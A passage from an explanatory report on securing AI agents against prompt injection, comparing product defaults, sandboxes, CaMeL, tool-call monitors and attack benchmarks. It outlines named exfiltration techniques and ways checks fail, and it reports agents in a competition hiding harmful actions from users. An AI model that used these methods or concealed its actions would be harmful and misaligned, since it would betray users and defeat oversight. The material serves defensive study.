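OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions page, advises people to begin with "Ask for approval" for most tasks. In the ChatGPT desktop app, users must enable Auto-review and full access in the settings before these options appear in the menu, and enabling them does not select them.

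GitHub made a similar Copilot feature, assisted permissions, generally available on 26 October (GitHub, 2026). A model evaluates each request to run a command, open a file path or visit a web address. Requests it judges clearly safe go ahead, and the user decides on the rest. Developers select the mode themselves unless an administrator makes it the default.

| Product | If the user changes nothing | Status of the automatic check |
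|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, interactive | A model checks actions | Default on all plans, with exceptions |
| Claude Code, non-interactive | Actions that need approval do not run | Opt-in |
| Codex | The user answers prompts | Opt-in |
| GitHub Copilot | The user answers prompts | Opt-in, unless an administrator sets it |

When an action is doubtful, Anthropic's auto mode blocks it and sends the agent to look for another way, while GitHub's Copilot asks the user. Copilot therefore still depends on human judgement, but it removes many of the routine prompts that wear people out. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment suggests that people might pay more attention if they saw fewer prompts, but GitHub has not published a test of that.

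### Moving labels and two attacks

These dates matter when someone describes a test as using an agent "out of the box". In mid-2026, the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, reported that prompt injection could make popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI run an attacker's code while checking third-party software for security problems. It presented this as a danger in a widely advertised use, so many readers would assume it meant the products as shipped. But auto mode was still opt-in then, so any test that relied on it used a setting someone had switched on, even if everything else was untouched. After 14 August, the same test on a Pro plan would have used the default.

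Rehberger's August attack worked under a default setting. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that he tried three variants five times each and got Claude Code in auto mode to run malicious code in 60 to 80% of attempts. Such small samples show that the attack works but are weak evidence of how often it would succeed elsewhere. Willison's later correction, that the model never followed a planted instruction, matters for classifying the attack but does not reduce the harm to the user.

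According to Rehberger, Anthropic replied that auto mode was working as designed and called it a convenience feature that relies on a best-effort check and does not guarantee security. The company's documentation also says the mode does not guarantee safety. The reply is harder to reconcile with the August announcement, which reported that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure and that no attack had succeeded against it in an evaluation by Trajectory Labs. A check can be much better than a tired user and still fail against a determined attacker, but a person who accepts the default may learn only that it is better.

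Willison asked for independent confirmation of those results three weeks before he wrote about Rehberger's attack. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious package that a project's instructions tell the agent to run. Auto mode's default rules allow an agent to install packages that the project already lists, and installing a package was enough to compromise Cursor in NVIDIA's test. Each step in such an attack can look like ordinary work, so a reviewer who judges one action at a time may have no reason to refuse any of them. In *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026), Willison agrees with Rehberger that only a sandbox makes agents safe to run where an attacker might target them.

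Anthropic and AI Now agree that approval prompts fail when people are tired or hurried, but they draw different conclusions. Anthropic replaces the person with a model for most work but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. AI Now argues that no reviewer can fix a model that confuses data with instructions. It advises against using any agent that reads untrusted data and can run arbitrary code, and it makes no exception for agents that ask for approval first.

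## Sandboxes, network limits and data-flow rules

A sandbox puts the same limits on a hijacked agent as on any other, so it does not depend on anyone recognising an attack. Suppose that in the running example the model obeys the attacker's page, tries to open the password file in the project folder and send the contents out, and no reviewer steps in. The limits on the agent then determine whether it can read the file and send the contents out.

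### Files and processes

A file sandbox typically confines a coding agent, and any program it starts, to the project folder. This protects the rest of the machine, such as the developer's other projects and the keys to other servers, but not the passwords, which are inside the folder. To protect the password file too, the developer has to move it out of the folder or block access to it by name.

A prompt injection can cause damage after the agent's work leaves the sandbox. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) points out that a hijacked coding agent could write a dangerous web request into the project's code instead of making the request itself. The request would then send data out when the developer runs the program outside the sandbox.

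A list of safe commands is a weaker boundary, as PromptArmor showed with Cortex, a coding agent from the data company Snowflake. Cortex ran some commands without asking the user, including one that displays a file. Willison describes how an instruction planted in a code repository got Cortex to run that command with another nested inside it, which fetched and ran the attacker's code. The official US record, NIST's *CVE-2026-6442 Detail*, attributes the flaw to faulty checking of commands, which let them run outside the sandbox without the user's consent.

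Snowflake fixed the check in version 1.0.25. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-6442*, which rates the flaw 8.3 out of 10, the fix installs automatically when the user restarts the program. Willison distrusts such lists in general, because a command's text doesn't reliably show everything the command can do. He prefers to assume that a command might do anything its process is allowed to do, and to restrict the process.

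### Network addresses

The theft fails if the agent cannot reach the attacker's server. For this reason, PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist* ranks control of outgoing traffic among the most important parts of a sandbox. But the developer asked the agent to read a page on the attacker's site, so a list of permitted domains has to include that site. The request that fetches the page and the request that sends the passwords go to the same server and differ only in the rest of the address.

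Stored pages, which Codex's web search uses by default, avoid this problem because the attacker's server receives nothing.

In the Claude chat application, Anthropic limited the page-fetching tool to addresses that the user had typed or that Claude's search tool had returned. The software enforced this limit without needing a model to judge whether a request looked suspicious. If a planted instruction told Claude to add private data to an address, the software blocked the request because neither the user nor the search tool had supplied that exact address.

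The rule had an exception for links on pages that Claude had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison reported that Ayush Paul had used this exception to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Paul's site had one link for each letter, and he persuaded Claude to spell out the answers by following the links. Each choice among *N* links reveals log₂ *N* bits, or about 4.7 bits for 26 letters. A ten-letter name takes ten visits. Radware's ZombieAgent had extracted data from ChatGPT on the same principle. Anthropic fixed this by removing the exception, so Claude can no longer follow links it finds on fetched pages, including links from one page of a manual to the next.

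Claude Cowork's list of permitted domains failed for a different reason. The list included Anthropic's API, where any customer can store files. PromptArmor planted text containing a key to the attacker's Anthropic account, and the agent uploaded the user's files to that account. The list allowed the upload because it restricted which servers could receive data, but not which accounts. Superhuman's permission for Google's document site had the same weakness.

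TechNadu's *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* reported that Anthropic responded by updating Cowork's virtual machine to restrict file access. This reduces what an attacker can take, but to block the exfiltration route itself, Anthropic would need a rule about accounts, such as rejecting any key that does not belong to the user.

### Short-lived credentials

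If the file in the project folder held a key that expired after an hour and opened only a test database, the attacker would gain little by stealing it. Expiry matters most when an attacker waits before using a stolen key. The intruder who published the unauthorised Cline release used a token that still worked more than a week after Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow.

A hijacked agent can still misuse a short-lived credential during the session. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give access to a system without determining which actions its holder may take there. Google has gone further with its personal agent, Gemini Spark. According to Willison, Google told business customers in May 2026 that each task runs in a new, isolated virtual machine and that the agent never sees the user's credentials. An agent that cannot see a password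 cannot leak it, but it may still be able to act through the accounts the password opens.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns these choices into a design rule. It names three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties unless a person supervises it or another reliable check is in place. The rule resembles Willison's lethal trifecta, but C also covers changes such as deleting files, so the rule addresses sabotage as well as theft.

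The developer could comply in three ways. The agent could read only pages from trusted sources (B and C), work in a container with no passwords or private code (A and C), or keep access to both the page and the project but be unable to send anything out or make changes unsupervised (A and B). Meta also allows a one-way switch during a session. The agent could first research the open web without access to private data, then lose its outside connection before it opens the project.

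The rule fits coding agents poorly because editing files already changes state. After the switch, the planted text is still in the agent's context and can corrupt the code the agent writes. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not prevent less serious results, such as misinformation in an answer, and that users may confirm a warning without reading it. Unread warnings are a serious problem because human approval is one of Meta's two preferred ways to supervise an agent that needs all three properties. Anthropic's experiment showed how often such approval fails.

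### Separating planning from reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply a stricter principle, that an agent's design must make it impossible for untrusted input to trigger any consequential action once the agent has read it. They doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model, so they propose six design patterns that make agents somewhat less general.

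| Pattern | How it works | Effect on the developer's request |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from fixed actions and never sees the results | The agent could open the page but not summarise it |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading anything untrusted | The plan has no step that opens the passwords |
| Map-reduce | Isolated models each read one document and return a tightly limited answer | Works for sorting many pages, not for a free-text summary |
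| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads, with no tools | The reading model writes the summary, and the planner never sees it |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and reading models | The program fetches the page and returns a summary |
| Context minimisation | The software removes text from the context once it has served its purpose | Little help, since it mainly guards against instructions in the request itself |

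A fixed plan does not protect the content of each step. If a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, a planted calendar entry can still rewrite the message, though it cannot add a recipient.

In the team's safest design for a coding agent that reads online documentation, a reading model converts each page into a formal description of the functions it documents, with strict limits such as a 30-character maximum for function names. This conversion is likely to remove any injected instruction, but it also removes the explanations and examples that programmers often go to the page for.

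### How CaMeL works

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL in 2025 on the code-then-execute pattern. The name stands for "capabilities for machine learning", and a capability here is a tag that records where a value came from and who may receive it. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, and *CaMeLoT* (2026) describe how it works:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, and writes a Python program for the task.
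2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. The interpreter stores each tool's output as a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. When the program needs to make sense of untrusted text, it calls a second, quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value.
5. The interpreter tags every value and carries the tags over to anything computed from it.
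6. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the tags with security policies and blocks calls that break them.

For the developer's request, the program would be something like this:

```
page = fetch(requested_address)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this page", page)
show_user(summary)
```

The planted instruction reaches the quarantined model, which may well follow it. But the program has no line that opens the password file, and the quarantined model cannot add one, so the attacker can only spoil the summary.

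Let *u* be the user's request, *d* the tool descriptions and *v* everything the tools return. The planning model produces a program π = P(u, d), and the interpreter runs π on *v*. An attacker may control *v*, but π does not depend on it. Untrusted data can therefore influence which branch of the program runs, but cannot add a new branch. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this property control-flow integrity.

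The policies cover the separate danger that an intact program can still send private data to an attacker. Suppose the developer had asked the agent to email the summary to the contact address on the page. The attacker chooses that address, so the program would send the summary to the attacker. A policy can forbid sending private data to any recipient taken from an untrusted source.

According to the survey *SoK* (2026), CaMeL's main assumptions are that the user's request is trustworthy and that someone has written the policies correctly. A developer who pastes text from the attacker's page into the request breaks the first assumption. *SoK* also warns of side channels, and of data flows that the policies permit individually but that are harmful in combination.

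### What CaMeL costs and where it leaks

CaMeL's designers tested it on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, banking, travel and messaging tasks that researchers use to test attacks on agents. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites the published result that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an agent with no defence.

Later tests found a larger drop in completed tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with the policies off and then on. With no attack present, the share of tasks completed fell from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo-v2.5. The margins of error are wide with only 16 tasks, but a different system with similar rules also completed fewer messaging tasks, falling from 15 of 21 to eight. Many ordinary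 requests, such as paying the bill in a file, need the kind of data flow that a strict policy forbids.

In the attacked runs that finished, five of 622 attacks succeeded with the policies off and none of 588 with them on. On this benchmark, the policies removed a risk of under 1% and reduced the agent's usefulness by nearly half. This comparison probably undervalues the policies, because in 97 of the 144 pairings of task and attack, a normal plan for the task would never contain the tool calls the attack needs. Separating planning from reading is enough to stop those attacks, so the policies add little. An attacker who knew the user's task would choose an attack from the other 47 pairings.

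An agent that fails at every task, including the attacker's, can also get a perfect security score. *MetaPermit* (2026) found that much of CaMeL's apparent protection in its tests came from runs that blocked the attack but did not finish the user's task. Typically, the program retrieved the right documents but stopped before using them.

Garby and colleagues also found weaknesses in the guarantee. One task told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planning model wrote a program that could carry out any instruction in the file, so separating planning from reading no longer gave any protection.

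CaMeL can also leak information through a variable that a program leaves unchanged. Suppose a flag starts as "yes", and the program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. CaMeL tags the flag as secret if the program changes it but leaves it untagged otherwise, even though an unchanged flag shows that the balance isn't low. Information also leaks through the software that restarts failed programs, which the interpreter doesn't track. Whether a policy blocks a program can depend on a secret, so a restart can reveal one bit of that secret, and an attacker who can trigger repeated retries can extract all of it.

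Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, on a small programming language with a computer-checked proof that no tagged data escapes tracking. With GPT-5.2, it completed 75% of the banking tasks while enforcing its rules, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks across three models. It stayed useful partly through "endorsement", in which the planning model can approve a particular use of untrusted data before the agent reads that data. In both successful attacks, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a file specified, and the attacker had replaced the file. Data-flow rules cannot prevent such attacks when the user has told the agent to act on whatever the untrusted text says.

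CaMeL's protection also doesn't extend to several agents working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each running CaMeL, to fetch job applicants' details from a database and send a summary to a colleague. The coordinating agent put the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated those instructions as coming from its user, obeyed a command planted in the database, and emailed the data to an outsider.

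The fix, multi-CaMeL, makes agents pass instructions and data to each other separately. Across five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0% with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without any defence, so the benchmark's attacks are weak by current standards.

The same study gives some reason to expect the loss in task success to shrink as models improve. On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, running CaMeL on each agent lowered success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by less than one further point for those two. However, all of these runs had the policies switched off, so the results leave out tasks that a policy would forbid, which even a stronger model could not complete.

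Designs that plan in advance suit tasks with predictable steps better than tasks like debugging, where each error message determines what to try next. On *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark of more open-ended tasks, the GPT-4o agent completed far fewer tasks with every defence tested than it did undefended. Frequent replanning also greatly increases the amount of text processed. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted such designs to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The extra text processed was 1.88 times the undefended agent's amount for a CaMeL-style design and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, another data-tracking system, which consults its planner at every step.

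### Treating the model as untrusted

Aljumaily and colleagues keep the ordinary agent, which reads everything in one context, and put a strict gatekeeper around it. Their paper, from November 2026, calls the gatekeeper a monitor. It is ordinary software that handles every tool call the model proposes:

1. It rewrites the call's details, such as file paths and recipients, in a standard form, so that an attacker cannot disguise them.
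2. It checks whether the user's request authorises this tool with these details.
3. It applies a confidentiality rule to calls that could send private data out.
4. It runs the call if all the checks pass and refuses it otherwise.

The monitor runs only the calls that request *u* authorises, a set written A(u). The worst possible harm is therefore that of the worst call in A(u), whatever the model does. The developer's request authorises fetching one page and showing a summary, so the monitor would block a call to open the password file, and would also block any call to send it.

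The guarantee holds only if the policies and tools are correct and the monitor is uncompromised, and it does not cover hidden channels. Someone also has to work out A(u) for each request. The team wrote the authorised calls for its 13 test tasks and used the same definition to judge which attacks succeeded, so part of the good result follows from the test's design.

The study compared monitors of increasing strictness. It tested each one on 33 disguised versions of harmful calls, then ran 156 attacks per defence against each of two small open models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B.

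| Monitor | Disguised calls let through (of 33) | Attack success, 1.5B model | Attack success, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 66% | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 27 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple checks on details | 18 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened checks on details | 6 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task, plus the confidentiality rule | 1 | 1% | 8% |

Limiting an agent to a list of permitted tools helps little, because attackers can usually do harm with a tool the task needs. Hardened checks did no better than simple ones against the two models, but only because the planted instructions did not use disguises. Even with the strictest monitor in place, one model proposed the tool call the attacker wanted in 64% of cases and the other in 84%. Every attack that got through falsified a report that the agent had permission to write.

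With the strictest monitor, the larger model still completed 99% of harmless tasks, and the smaller model's rate rose from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked the model's own mistakes. Both models are small and easily fooled, and the tasks had short, predictable plans, so the results are weak evidence of how much a monitor would obstruct a current coding agent.

The paper also proposes tracking untrusted data, a technique called taint tracking. Once the agent has read the attacker's page, the software marks the whole session as tainted, and a person must approve even modest actions that the monitor would otherwise allow. In a simulation with a fully hijacked model, this cut the remaining harm by 62%, from 0.69 to 0.26 on a ten-point scale. But the simulated reviewer initially catches 90% of bad actions, several times the rate that Anthropic measured in real people. With only the reviewer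 and no monitor, the hijacked model always eventually succeeded by repeating its requests. A fixed limit on requests per task reduced the damage.

The "taint" check in *AgentVisor* (Ying, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a second model's judgement of whether a tool call serves the user's goal, so it gives no guarantee. The design is closer to Claude Code's auto mode than to a monitor with fixed rules. The second model never sees the raw web page, so an attacker cannot address it directly through planted text. *AgentVisor* reports an attack success rate of 0.65% with a 1.45% loss of usefulness, but the tests covered only hand-written attacks, not attacks tuned against the checker.

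### ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI offered Lockdown Mode to large organisations in February 2026 and extended it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the setting limits web browsing to stored pages. ChatGPT cannot retrieve images from the web or download files for analysis, and code written in its Canvas editor cannot use the network. The setting turns off Deep Research and agent mode, in which ChatGPT operates a browser. On personal accounts, it also blocks live access and changes to connected services when these conflict with its protections.

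Lockdown Mode leaves several routes open, including memory, file uploads and conversation sharing, which work as before. In company workspaces, administrators choose which connected apps remain available, and OpenAI warns that those apps can still leak data. The mode does not affect network access in Codex, so the developer in the running example would gain nothing by turning it on. Users can also switch Lockdown Mode off for a single chat.

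Lockdown Mode is optional because it removes features that many people use ChatGPT for, and OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) calls it "not necessary for most users".

Willison welcomed Lockdown Mode because its limits do not depend on a model's judgement. He also inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI's explanation supports this inference. It says that Lockdown Mode disables some features entirely because OpenAI cannot give strong guarantees for them, yet those features are available in ordinary use. OpenAI lists sandboxing, monitoring and defences against data hidden in web addresses among the protections that every user gets, and a user with little to steal may reasonably settle for those.

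### What products enforce by default

The makers' descriptions show large differences in what a user gets without changing anything.

| Product | Limits on files and programs | Limits on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | Sandbox allows edits in the project folder | Commands have no network access; search uses stored pages |
| Codex in the cloud | Runs on OpenAI's machines; secrets removed before the agent starts | Internet access off at launch, with an option to enable it |
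| Claude Code, interactive | Edits the project folder freely; a checking model judges most commands | A checking model judges most requests |
| Claude Cowork | Runs in a virtual machine | Listed domains only, as of January 2026 |
| Claude chat | – | Opens only addresses from the user or from search |
| ChatGPT | Sandboxed | Live browsing, with defences against data hidden in addresses |
| Gemini Spark for businesses | New virtual machine for each task | Traffic passes through a gateway that screens for sensitive data |

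Codex and Claude Code do similar work but have different kinds of default protection. A command that Codex runs in its sandbox cannot contact the attacker's server, even if both the model and the user have been fooled. In Claude Code's auto mode, the same command reaches the server if the checking model wrongly allows it. Codex loses this advantage once the user approves a command that needs the network or enables network access for the whole project.

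Browser agents are harder to confine because they are built to visit live sites and often use the owner's logins. Willison signed in to his Cloudflare account, then used Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension, to find a setting there. The task needed a logged-in account and a live connection, so he relied on watching the agent closely. Meta suggests running a browsing agent in a sandbox with no saved logins, which is safer but would not have worked for this task. OpenAI turned agent mode off in Lockdown Mode instead of trying to restrict it.

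### Why strong limits are often off

A coding agent with no network access cannot install a missing package or check current documentation. Users notice these failures within minutes but never see the thefts that the limit prevented. After too many failures, they may switch to bypass mode, so a moderately strict default that people keep can prevent more harm than a very strict one that they turn off.

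As a compromise, OpenAI lets users loosen some limits with a warning. When a developer opens the setting that gives Codex internet access, OpenAI displays an "Elevated Risk" label and explains what will change. It plans to remove these labels once its safeguards have improved enough for general use.

European law will soon restrict this choice. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. Annex I requires manufacturers to supply products with a "secure by default configuration" and a way to reset them to their original state, unless a manufacturer and a business customer agree otherwise for a tailor-made product. The requirement applies where the manufacturer's own risk assessment shows it is relevant. The Act does not prescribe a sandbox, a closed network or any other specific limit for AI agents.

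An agent that people install on their computers would normally count as such a product, together with the maker's online services that it needs to work, but a service that people use only through a website generally would not. Manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, but the duty to ship secure defaults applies only from 11 December 2027. Products placed on the market before then have to meet that duty only if the maker substantially modifies them afterwards.

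## What security tests assume about the attacker and the deployment

A company defending its default settings will usually cite an attack success rate, but these rates can differ widely for the same model. In an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned in the summer of 2026, no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Rehberger's archive attack, which Willison discussed in August, succeeded against the same model in Claude Code in most of his tries.

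All three results can be right, because the testers made different assumptions about what the attacker knows, where they can place text, how many tries they get and whether they adapt their attacks to the target. The testers also had different tools and safeguards active and counted different outcomes as success.

### Well-informed attackers

Gray Swan also ran the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Its 41 scenarios covered agents that call tools (18), coding agents (15) and agents that operate a computer through its screen (8). Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. About 3.2% of the attempts succeeded. The rate was 4.82% for tool-calling agents, 3.13% for computer-use agents and 2.51% for coding agents. It ranged across models from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

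Dziemian and colleagues let competitors see the conversation and the target action in advance, a threat model they call more permissive than typical real conditions. They also asked vendors to turn off the filters that some run by default, so for those vendors the competition did not test the service that customers receive.

In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also concealed it in its final answer to the user. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in about half of those, which gives the 8.5% success rate. Opus 4.5 concealed it only 24% of the time, so its 0.5% success rate implies a harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. An attacker stealing a password file may not care whether the user finds out afterward, in which case the 16% and 2% figures are the relevant ones.

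The choice of denominator matters even more. The team divided successes by all attempts, including early experiments that competitors abandoned. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts. Competitors beat it in 13 of the 37 scenarios that count towards the results, and beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Opus 4.5's failure rate is therefore 0.5% per attempt but 35% per scenario.

The team describes these rates as an upper bound, which is reasonable given what the attackers knew but less so given their skill. The rates average experts with beginners, and a few skilled competitors contributed a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information would probably succeed more often than average.

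Hofer and colleagues treat an attacker's knowledge of the user's task separately from its access to the model. An attacker with white-box access can inspect the model's internals, while one with black-box access can only send it text and read the replies. In their tests, more access did not produce better attacks. On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a white-box method succeeded 24.1% of the time, while a black-box search in which GPT-5 wrote the attacks succeeded 45.2% of the time. They attribute this to the white-box method being unstable at practical amounts of computing. A tester who gives the attacker full access has therefore not necessarily tested the model against the strongest attacker. Against GPT-5 itself, the black-box search succeeded about 5% of the time.

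### Where the text arrives

Zhao and colleagues assumed a less informed attacker and a more exposed agent, an OpenClaw installation with working accounts. They used the same prepared attacks on every model. Success rates differed greatly between channels, which the overall rates don't show.

| Channel | Cases per model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% |
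| Links to code repositories | 4 | 50% | 50–100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 2–20% |
| Local documents | 50 | 0% | 0–50% |
| Online tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0–20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 10.7–29.6% |

The total depends heavily on how many cases the testers wrote for each channel. If each of the five channels counted equally, the rate for Opus 4.6 would be 30.4% instead of 10.7%. Without group chat, the total would be 3 failures in 154 cases, or 1.9%. An OpenClaw owner can ignore the total and look at the rows for the channels they have connected.

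The group-chat result is mostly due to OpenClaw's software. Its default group policy let any member of a chat address the assistant, so a stranger who could not message it privately could still instruct it in a group. The software passed group members' messages to the model under the same role tag as the owner's, whereas emails and web pages arrived under the tag for tool output. Because the stranger's messages had the wrong tag, even a model that obeyed its role tags perfectly would have followed the stranger's instructions.

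The user's request also affects the result. In the local-document cases, the user asked the agent to review a to-do list and complete the items in order, and the attacker had added an item. An agent that carried out that item was doing more or less what the user had asked. In the email cases, the user asked the agent to check five recent messages and reply, which gave it less reason to follow instructions in the messages. The requests may partly explain why GLM-5 failed in half of the document cases but only 6% of the email cases.

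Zhao and colleagues ran each case once and note that they give no confidence intervals. One failure in 50 emails is consistent with a true rate of up to about 10%, and four repository cases are too few to estimate a rate. The study's strength is that the researchers ran a real installation and, where an attack had a concrete effect, such as a sent email or a changed firewall setting, checked for that effect.

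### Attacks that adapt

A fixed set of attacks is easy to run and repeat. *CodeIPI* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute's test of coding agents, had 35 attacked samples and 10 harmless ones as of its April update. The agent worked in a container with no outbound connections, and the reported runs used a prompt that warned it about such attacks. This setup can show whether an agent goes after a planted secret, but the secret can never reach an attacker. If an agent resisted all 35 attacks, the result would still be consistent with similar attacks succeeding up to about 8% of the time, and stronger attacks could succeed more often.

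Real attackers can revise an attack that fails. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes an earlier public challenge in which competitors tried to make an email assistant call a tool without permission, and could adapt their emails to its defences. Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025) explains that each combination of scenario, model and defence was a separate level. The defences included two kinds of classifier, a second model acting as judge, and a combination of all the defences. Such a design measures how long a defence lasts against attackers who adapt to it.

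A low success rate for fixed attacks can reveal little about how an agent will fare against a persistent attacker. *PIPETTE* trains agents to resist prompt injection, and Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* reports that ready-made attacks succeeded against its agents less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who kept rewriting their text for around 250 tries succeeded on up to 4 of 40 tasks, or 10%. The two percentages are not directly comparable, because the researchers picked those 40 tasks after simple attacks had worked on them against an unprotected model.

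A large number of successful attacks can also be misleading. In the same research, one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The team retrained the model on each collection and then tried three new attacks on it. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers think the tools mostly reworded a few tricks. Similarly, in Gray Swan's competition, 63 nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

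At the start of 2026, few developers published results for repeated attack attempts. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5.2 did not show how the attack success rate changed with more attempts, and that Google's document for Gemini 3 gave only the improvement relative to earlier models.

### Attacks that wait

A test can also miss an attack by ending too early. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues, September 2026) compared ordinary injections, designed to trigger an action immediately, with delayed ones, designed to trigger the same action after a later event. That event could be as routine as the user politely ending the conversation.

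The tests covered nine products, including Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot, with 30 attempts at each of the two kinds of attack per product. For the coding agents, the attacker's text was in a repository that the user asked the agent to download and read. The user then sent a harmless follow-up message. An attempt succeeded if planted private data reached the attacker's server. The ninth product was Google Assistant, where the attacks were meant to trigger actions such as controlling devices and deleting calendar events.

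Ordinary injections succeeded in 0% of attempts on eight products and 3% on Gemini CLI. Delayed injections succeeded in 43% of attempts on Codex, the lowest rate, 50% on Claude Code and 83% on Gemini CLI, the highest. The margins are wide because each rate is based on 30 attempts, but the reported intervals for the 43% result (27 to 61%) and for a result of zero (0 to 11%) do not overlap.

Both kinds of attack had two turns to work, so the extra message alone cannot explain the gap. A larger experiment on seven models, run outside any product, used 896 matched pairs. Each pair had an ordinary and a delayed version of an attack, with the same goal and carrier document. On average, the ordinary version worked 2.4% of the time and the delayed version 16.5%. For Grok 4.20, the rates were 0% and 34.2%. The ordinary version never worked in the second turn on any model.

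SecAlign, a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection, ignored every ordinary injection but carried out 11.8% of the delayed ones, all after the later event. One possible reason is that the planted text was by then part of the conversation's history instead of newly arrived outside content. Szczepaniak and colleagues also point out that existing defences had never been exposed to examples of this kind.

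The figures for products do not show how larger models would have done, because the team mostly used small or cheap ones, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code and a "mini" model at low reasoning effort in Codex. The figures may also become outdated, since vendors can now train on the delayed attacks the team described. The team's own detector, which screens text before the agent reads it, cut attack success in a simulated office from 34.3% to 3.0% while wrongly flagging about 5% of harmless documents, but the team did not harden it against attackers who adapt.

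The result still undermines any low score from a one-turn test. In Gray Swan's competition, an attack succeeded only if the agent read the planted text and took the harmful action within a single turn, which could include several tool calls. An attack that waited for the user's next message would have counted as a failure.

### Who is harmed

Most tests record whether an attack succeeded but not who was harmed. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Price?*, built StakeBench to distinguish three possible victims of an attack on a shopping agent: the user, the sellers and the shopping site. They ran it on a working copy of an online shop, where attackers could write only what ordinary participants can, such as reviews, ratings and product details.

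The team tested two browsing agents, NanoBrowser and BrowserUse, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the 3,168 runs, 1,872 used indirect injection, and the success rate ranged from 41.67% to 68.59% across the four combinations of agent and model. Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate by 27 percentage points in NanoBrowser and by less than one point in BrowserUse, so a score for the model alone would not have predicted either result.

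| Intended victim | Attack succeeded | User's own task disrupted |
|---|---|---|
| User | 50% | 19% |
| Seller | 57–60% | 35–39% |
| Shopping site | 46–48% | 35% |

Attacks on the user worked about half the time and usually left the shopping task intact, so the user might see the expected purchase and notice nothing. A successful attack can also leave the user almost unharmed. If a planted review steers the agent to a particular product, the user may get something acceptable, while a competing seller loses the sale and the site's rankings become less reliable. A company that sells a shopping agent and a company that runs a shop could therefore need different fixes even if the overall attack success rate is the same.

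Attacks in StakeBench succeeded often partly because the attacker's goal was close to the user's. When the planted text promoted a product in the category the user wanted, the attack worked 71 to 79% of the time. The rate fell to around 30% for a product in another category, and for an action other than a purchase it was 6% in BrowserUse and 28% in NanoBrowser. Reviews are supposed to influence what a shopper buys, so promoting a product in the same category is hard to distinguish from ordinary persuasion. StakeBench's rates therefore don't measure the chance that a review could make an agent steal a password.

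The results also depended on where the agent started. BrowserUse followed the planted text in 97.2% of runs that began at that text, but in 70.8% of runs that began on the shop's home page, because it sometimes failed before reaching the text. A more capable agent might look more vulnerable in this test simply because it reaches the text more often.

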